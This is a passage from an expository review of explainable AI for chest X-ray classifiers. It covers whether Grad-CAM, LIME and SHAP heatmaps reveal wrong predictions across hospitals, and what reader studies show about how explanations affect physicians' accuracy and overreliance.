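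Adding enrichment harmed the DenseNet-121 detector in Hanoi because the relationship between enrichment and correctness was reversed there. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned a negative weight for enrichment (−0.071, standardized). In Hanoi, high enrichment was a sign that a flag was correct, and the weight became +0.348 when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector on labelled films from there.

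The negative weight was small, and enrichment alone was no better than chance at the NIH, so the relationship went from almost none to moderately positive. However, the change does not seem specific to Grad-CAM, because it also appeared with LIME and SHAP. On samples of up to 500 films per hospital, the AUROC of enrichment for DenseNet-121 rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP.

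Much of the change probably comes from the mix of findings. For example, maps for infiltration, a loose term for hazy shadowing in the lung, had low enrichment at both hospitals. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration on 195 films, but only 58 films in the whole test set had it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. That alone makes low enrichment look like a sign of error, even if enrichment cannot distinguish a correct infiltration flag from a wrong one. At the NIH, infiltration was the most common finding, with 3,893 positive films, so its flags were much more likely to be right.

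Comparing flags for the same finding removes this effect and most of the signal. Enrichment then beat chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and hospital for DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for the transformer, whereas the margin beat chance in 14 and 18. The hospitals also differ in other ways. VinDr-CXR has cleaner labels and contains only films taken with the beam entering from the back, whereas the beam entered from the front in almost two in five NIH test films.

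Refitting the detector with local labels corrected the direction of the weight but did not clearly improve the flags at any site. A hospital that set up such a check before installing a classifier could therefore make error detection worse, and would need its own labelled films to find out.

### Why a false alarm can have a plausible map

A nipple can cast a small round shadow over the lung that resembles a nodule. If a classifier mistakes it for one, the features for "nodule" respond strongly at that spot, the logit rises and the heatmap shows a bright patch there. The map is faithful and highlights a plausible location for a nodule, but the prediction is wrong. The radiologist has to recognize the nipple on the film to catch the error.

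The same reasoning applies to any confident false alarm by DenseNet-121, because its class activation map distributes the score, minus a constant, over the film. A high score requires strong evidence somewhere, and that evidence is usually in the chest whether or not there is disease. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1, so a rule that rejected maps concentrated outside the chest would reject very few flags, even though about half or more of all flags were wrong. Zain and colleagues' audit of wrong labels on VinDr-CXR supports this, since the maps often highlighted a real abnormality even though the label was wrong.

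The transformer has no such link between map and score, and 21% to 51% of its Grad-CAM maps fell below 1. Those maps often looked wrong for both correct and incorrect flags.

### Whether poor maps explain the result

A bad heatmap method could hide a difference between right and wrong predictions, so Chapagai and colleagues also tested the maps themselves. The hit rates show that location was a weakness, especially for the transformer:

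| Share of annotated findings hit by the Grad-CAM peak | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| CheXpert | 0.541 | 0.368 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.327 | 0.224 |

Results varied widely around these averages. DenseNet-121's peak fell inside the box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but for only 5.3% of pleural thickening (scarring of the lung's lining) in Hanoi. The transformer's peak never fell inside the box for an infiltration or a pneumothorax in the NIH films.

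Both sets of maps depended on what the networks had learned. After the final layer was randomized, the average rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer. After the last block was randomized too, the correlations were −0.006 and 0.154, respectively.

Which explanation methods agreed depended on the classifier. For DenseNet-121, the enrichment scores from Grad-CAM and SHAP had rank correlations of 0.657 to 0.792, but LIME agreed only weakly with either (0.063 to 0.454). For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately (0.508 to 0.615), while Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both (0.079 to 0.222), so Chapagai and colleagues relied on LIME and SHAP for that model. Replacing Grad-CAM did not help, since enrichment scores from LIME and SHAP detected the transformer's errors with AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544, where 0.5 is chance.

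### What the test could not detect

Enrichment measures only whether attribution lies in the chest. If a classifier flags an effusion on the right and the map highlights the left lung, the score can be as high as for a perfect map. A map centred on a chest drain also scores well. A radiologist would notice both problems, so the study does not show whether people can detect errors that this score misses. Chapagai and colleagues did not run a reader study and acknowledge that they cannot say how radiologists would use the maps at a new hospital.

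A heatmap could help a human reader most in the drain example, because the classifier's confidence would not reveal the error. The hypothetical classifier is still fairly confident of pneumothorax after the lung has re-expanded, and a faithful heatmap would show the reader that it is relying on the drain. But the peak of a Grad-CAM heatmap usually misses such devices, so the reader could not count on seeing the problem.

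Label noise is another weakness, because some NIH flags counted as wrong were probably real findings that the text-mining program had missed. A good map for such a flag would count against enrichment. Label noise cannot explain the whole result, however, since enrichment was also at chance on the CheXpert films, which radiologists labeled, and the margin detected errors on the NIH films despite the same noise. The CheXpert test was small, though, with only 480 DenseNet-121 flags.

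### Signals that might still work

Disagreement between heatmap methods might flag a wrong prediction. If Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP highlight different places, the classifier's evidence may be scattered or weak. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that disagreement might behave differently from enrichment, but they did not test this. Much of the disagreement they measured may come from how the methods work, including LIME's weak match to the other two on DenseNet-121. Disagreement would be a useful warning only if it were greater for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same confidence. Testing this would take little extra work, because they already have all three kinds of map for hundreds of films per hospital.

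Heatmaps are more promising for flagging missed findings than false alarms. When DenseNet-121 missed a finding, its map for that finding was usually more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was truly absent. In most of these misses, the evidence fell just short of the threshold, and the margin already catches many of them. After refitting with local labels, however, adding enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at CheXpert, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. This analysis was exploratory. A hospital would also have to compute maps for all the findings the classifier did not flag.

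Maps may also help with monitoring across a whole hospital. DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated on the chest at CheXpert than at the NIH for five of the six findings compared. A shift like this could alert a hospital that its films differ from the training data, but it would not show whether the predictions had become less reliable. The transformer's average enrichment was higher at CheXpert than at the NIH.

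Chapagai and colleagues recommend using local labels first for the decision thresholds and confidence scores. A new threshold could recover many of the edema cases that both models missed on CheXpert, and none of the heatmap checks helped nearly as much.

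## What explanations do to physicians' decisions

A doctor may notice things in a heatmap that an automatic score misses, so only a test with doctors can show whether explanations improve decisions. In a reader study, clinicians diagnose a set of cases with different kinds of help, and researchers compare their answers with a reference standard. Reader studies of explanations have had conflicting results, partly because few make all the necessary comparisons.

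### What a reader study has to compare

A complete reader study has three arms: no AI, AI advice alone, and the same advice with an explanation. The no-AI arm is needed to tell whether the AI helps at all, and the advice-only arm to tell whether a benefit comes from the advice or the explanation. Each arm also needs cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong, because an explanation can help with one and harm with the other.

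If the advice is right in a share p of cases, the explanation changes overall accuracy by

Δ = p × Δ_right + (1 − p) × Δ_wrong

where Δ_right and Δ_wrong are the changes on cases with right and wrong advice. Suppose an explanation simply makes doctors agree with the AI 5 points more often on a yes-or-no question. Δ_right is then +5 and Δ_wrong is −5. With advice that is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 4 points, although nobody's judgment has improved. A study that included only correct advice would report a gain of 5 points and could not distinguish better judgment from more agreement. Better judgment would raise accuracy on both kinds of case.

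In the lung-lesion experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which used CheXpert films, radiologists also agreed with the AI more often when they saw heatmaps. They followed 82.1% of its correct predictions with heatmaps and 72.4% without, but the share of wrong predictions they overruled fell by 6.9 percentage points. The AI was right on 45 of the 50 films, so the formula gives a net gain in accuracy of 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about 8 points. Accuracy rose with heatmaps despite more overreliance (accepting wrong advice) because wrong advice was rare.

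The whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions in both arms, so their balanced accuracies imply that specificity, the share of lesion-free films they called clear, rose from about 68% to 77%. The study had no arm without AI, and the AI alone found only 71.4% of the lesions, so these radiologists might have done as well without it. They spent only about 10 seconds on each film.

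### Explanations of correct advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested the ideal case, in which the advice was always correct. They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest films but have little formal training in reading them. Each participant reviewed eight MIMIC-CXR cases with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, labelled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. Half of the cases also had arrows pointing to the evidence. A radiologist had written the advice and placed the arrows.

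The analysis covers six of the cases, since one film was normal, with nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 points for the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points for the radiologists (p = 0.120). Only the first result is statistically significant, but the analysis did not test whether the two effects differed, so the evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than the title suggests. The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as AI, they were right on 94.6% of cases, compared with 86.8% for the other physicians. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help radiologists too.

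A larger difficulty is that Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct whenever the physician agreed with the advice, so accuracy and agreement were the same measurement. They suspect that their participants would also have accepted wrong advice, because physicians in an earlier experiment with the same cases often did.

An experiment published in 2024 used eight cases from the same earlier study and added wrong advice. It tested 220 American physicians. Of the 220, 132 were radiologists and three-quarters were residents. Each physician received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's film, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

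| | Boxes on the film | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Only the difference with correct advice is too large to be chance. But every participant received some kind of explanation, so the boxes may have helped participants or the example images may have hindered them.

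The AI was also fictitious. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the example images to imitate an accurate system, so the explanations had no computation to reflect. The experiment therefore measures the effect of presentation, not of faithfulness. A box drawn by a radiologist who knows the diagnosis is much better placed than most computed heatmaps, whose peaks often miss the finding.

### Trust and wrong advice

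When the advice was wrong, physicians in the 2024 experiment were also wrong in about three-quarters of cases, whichever explanation they saw. They looked at each film before the advice appeared but did not enter a diagnosis then, so the advice may not have caused some of these errors.

The experiment also measured "simple trust", meaning reliance on advice without checking it. The score is the percentage by which a physician's diagnosis agrees with the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. It is negative when the physician diverges from the advice. If full agreement counts as 100%, accepting the advice after 10 seconds scores 10 and accepting it after 40 seconds scores 2.5. Boxes raised the score almost as much for wrong advice (a coefficient of 1.32) as for correct advice (1.37). An explanation that helped physicians judge the advice should have raised the score for correct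 advice and lowered it for wrong advice.

However, speed is an imperfect sign of trust. A physician can check a box drawn on the film faster than a second film, and someone who checked it properly in five seconds would still get a high score for simple trust. The physicians' ratings would not have shown any of this, because the type of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt.

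Wrong advice is most dangerous when a model's errors are systematic, and heatmaps are supposed to expose such models. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps do this, using models they had deliberately biased, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

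According to The Hospitalist, everyone first assessed two cases without AI and then six with predictions from ordinary and biased models. A random 226 participants saw heatmaps with the predictions and the other 231 did not. Accuracy without AI was 73%, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
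| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, and left the lungs mostly unmarked. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice this and ignore the predictions. The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports as not significant. Without heatmaps, most of the loss was in specificity, because participants diagnosed diseases patients did not have.

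This study is the most direct evidence on whether a heatmap that exposes a shortcut protects the reader from being misled. The shortcut was unusually easy to see because the heatmap highlighted bones, where nobody looks for pneumonia. A highlighted chest drain next to a collapsed lung would be harder to recognize as the wrong evidence. On the other hand, the participants were not radiologists, and they answered a web survey with no patient at risk. Someone who rarely sees heatmaps may not know that colour on the bones is a warning.

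### Explanations that can be wrong independently of the advice

In the 2024 experiment, radiologists drew explanations to match the advice. Real systems can give a good explanation of a wrong prediction, or a poor one of a correct prediction. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, therefore rated explanations and advice separately. Three radiologists scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. Combining a score above or below the median with right or wrong advice gives four situations:

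| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation mostly incorrect** | Revealing | Confusing |
| **Explanation mostly correct** | Misleading | Convincing |

In one misleading case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly. This can happen when a map marks a real abnormality and the text describes it accurately, but only the suggested cause is wrong. The rating measures clinical correctness, not faithfulness.

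Eighty-five doctors and medical students, trained in chest films but not specialist radiologists, each assessed 80 films, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. One network, a DenseNet attached to a text generator, supplied the predictions in every condition. Kayser and colleagues selected the films so that the network's predictions were correct for 70% of them. The text generator received the predicted finding and wrote a justification in the style of a radiology report.

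Averaged over all the cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. The differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases:

- When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.
- When the advice was wrong and the text was mostly correct, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.
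- When the advice was right and the explanation was poor, text gave the best results, 6.6 points above heatmaps, because participants accepted the advice anyway.

Text explanations increased agreement with the AI whether or not agreement was justified. Participants agreed with it in 67.3% of cases with text alone, and in 63.8% on average in the other conditions.

The effect of heatmaps on participants' accuracy depended on whether the map's quality matched the advice (a good map with right advice or a poor one with wrong advice). Compared with no explanation, accuracy tended to be higher when they matched and was 4.9 points lower when they did not. In matching cases, heatmaps and text together did best, at 6.3 points above no explanation, although another passage of the paper gives 4.3. Text alone was no better than no explanation in these cases.

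This result shows why it matters whether heatmaps look worse when the prediction is wrong. In the tests by Chapagai and colleagues, the concentration of colour on the chest hardly differed between right and wrong predictions. If the maps also look about the same to doctors in both cases, matching and mismatching cases would be about equally common, and their effects would largely cancel. The effects did cancel in the study by Kayser and colleagues, but the cases had been chosen to spread the explanation scores evenly, so the overall average does not predict the effect in a hospital.

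The participants' preferences poorly predicted what helped them. On average, they ranked the model with text first and the one with heatmaps last, below the model with no explanation. They estimated that the heatmap model was 17% less accurate than the text model, although both made the same predictions. Explanations also slowed them down. They spent 36.0 seconds per film with advice alone, 39.6 with a heatmap, and 43.1 with both a heatmap and text.

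### Images that exaggerate or remove a finding

Unlike a heatmap, a counterfactual image shows what change in the film would alter the score, for example a heart that grows as the score for cardiomegaly rises. Gifsplanation, one of the methods that Sun and colleagues tested on planted shortcuts, comes from *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* by Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021). It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a film x into a short code h and then redraws the film from that code. The method moves the code in the direction that changes the classifier's score f fastest:

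h_λ = h + λ × ∂f(D(h))/∂h

D is the part of the autoencoder that redraws the film. A positive λ exaggerates the features that raise the score, and a negative λ removes them. Playing the redrawn films in order gives a short animation. For a pneumothorax classifier that relies on a chest drain, the drain should fade as the score falls, while the edge of the lung changes little. The animation can show this only if the autoencoder can draw something as thin as a drain.

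Two radiologists reviewed 240 positive predictions, half of which were false alarms, with conventional heatmaps and with the animations. The animations raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.01) and their confidence in false alarms by 0.04 points (p = 0.57). The effect is in the right direction but very small. The animations did not lower confidence in false alarms, which they would need to do to help radiologists catch errors.

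The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise received generated counterfactual images, LIME explanations or layer-wise relevance propagation explanations. The counterfactual images scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Given Kayser and colleagues' result, higher trust and satisfaction are little evidence of better decisions.

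### Written reasoning from language models

The largest recent experiment on written reasoning used CT and MRI scans, not chest X-rays. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups received output from GPT-4, now an old model, each in a different format: a short answer with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

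| | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
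| Followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning was the only format with a significant gain over no AI, and it beat the short answer by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, but the last two rows give little support to that account. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses no more often with step-by-step reasoning than with a short answer, and they followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained mistakes.

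Another explanation is that GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in a regression, and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning over the short answer (P = 0.016). When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The second comparison is cleaner but uses fewer cases, most of which were easy for anyone with GPT-4's help. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's step-by-step output helped radiologists, but not that they benefited from reading the reasoning.

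The list of five diagnoses led to the most overreliance, perhaps because a list looks complete and discourages radiologists from considering other diagnoses. The cases also relied on text more than chest X-ray reading does. One description told the radiologists that MRI had shown a mass in the right eye socket.

The evidence on written reasoning is much thinner for chest films. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a small vision-language model from NVIDIA that works through a film region by region before listing abnormalities. Two radiologists each reported ten films, eight of them abnormal, three times: first without AI, then with a list of the model's findings, and then with its full reasoning and a draft report.

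The average time on abnormal films fell from about 5.5 minutes without AI to 2.5 minutes with the full reasoning, but it hardly changed on normal films. However, the radiologists had already read each film twice by the time they saw the reasoning, and they could copy the draft report instead of dictating their own. Either could explain the time saved, even if the reasoning didn't help.

Myronenko and colleagues did not measure whether the final reports were more accurate. The radiologists mostly agreed that the reasoning was correct (an average of about 4.5 out of 5) and that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions. Their belief that they were not biased is weak evidence about overreliance, since physicians in the 2024 experiment did not notice how explanations affected them. The radiologists did notice one case where the model reported a tube that was not there, but finding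 any errors they missed would require a comparison with a reference standard.

### Expertise, format and correctness

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare directly:

| Experiment | Readers | Images | Arms | Wrong advice | Source of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 106 radiologists, 117 other physicians | Six chest X-ray cases | Advice alone; arrows | None | A radiologist |
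| 2024 experiment | 132 radiologists, 88 other physicians | Eight chest X-ray cases | Boxes; example images | Two of eight cases | Radiologists |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Chest X-rays with case histories | No AI; AI alone; heatmap | From biased models | Neural networks |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students | 80 chest X-rays | AI alone; heatmap; text; both | 30% | A neural network |
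| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | 50 chest X-rays | AI alone; heatmap | Five of 50 films | A neural network |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | 20 CT or MRI cases | No AI; three text formats | 20–35% | GPT-4 |
| Myronenko and colleagues | Two radiologists | Ten chest X-rays | No AI; findings; reasoning | Not reported | A vision-language model |

Differences in expertise alone do not explain the conflicting results. Arrows significantly helped non-specialists in one experiment, and heatmaps significantly helped radiologists in another. In the 2024 experiment, when the AI's advice was correct, boxes worked better than example images for non-radiologists only if the displayed confidence was high, and for radiologists only if it was lower. The radiologists who designed the study had also drawn tighter boxes and picked more typical examples for high-confidence advice, so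 the displayed confidence may not have caused the difference.

In other specialties, adding an explanation to AI advice also does not reliably improve physicians' accuracy. The systematic review describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRI. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a SmoothGrad heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. Two experiments on skin cancer with similar explanations had different results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations produced no significant further gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%.

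Format explains more, but "text" and "heatmap" are too broad as categories. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, short, report-style justifications increased overreliance. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not increase it compared with a short answer, but its list of diagnoses increased it greatly. The readers also differed, and radiologists may be better than doctors in other fields at dismissing a fluent justification.

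How explanations affect physicians' decisions depends most on whether the advice and the explanation are correct. The clearest benefits on chest films come from experiments in which the advice was always or mostly right. When the explanations were hand-drawn arrows and boxes, correct advice also always came with a good explanation, which Kayser and colleagues call the "convincing" situation. Their own experiment included all four situations in their scheme, and the benefits and harms cancelled out.

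Jabbour and colleagues' result does not fit this account. A heatmap that highlights the bones when the model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia is a "revealing" explanation, so it should have helped. Differences between the tasks may explain why it didn't. Kayser and colleagues asked participants after every film how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right, and doubled the pay of the top fifth. Both would encourage people to examine the heatmap. Jabbour's participants had a whole case history to consider, and the heatmap was a small part of it. Doctors on a busy ward are probably more like Jabbour's participants. If so, training or prompting them to check which areas are highlighted might matter as much as improving the heatmap. An experiment could test this by showing all clinicians the same biased model and prompting half of them to check.

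None of these experiments varied faithfulness while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this with the planted shortcuts used to test heatmap methods. They could train a pneumothorax classifier to rely on chest drains, then show one group of radiologists maps that mark the drain and another group equally sharp maps that mark the edge of the lung. If faithful maps help radiologists catch errors, the first group should reject more of the false alarms on patients whose lungs have re-expanded.
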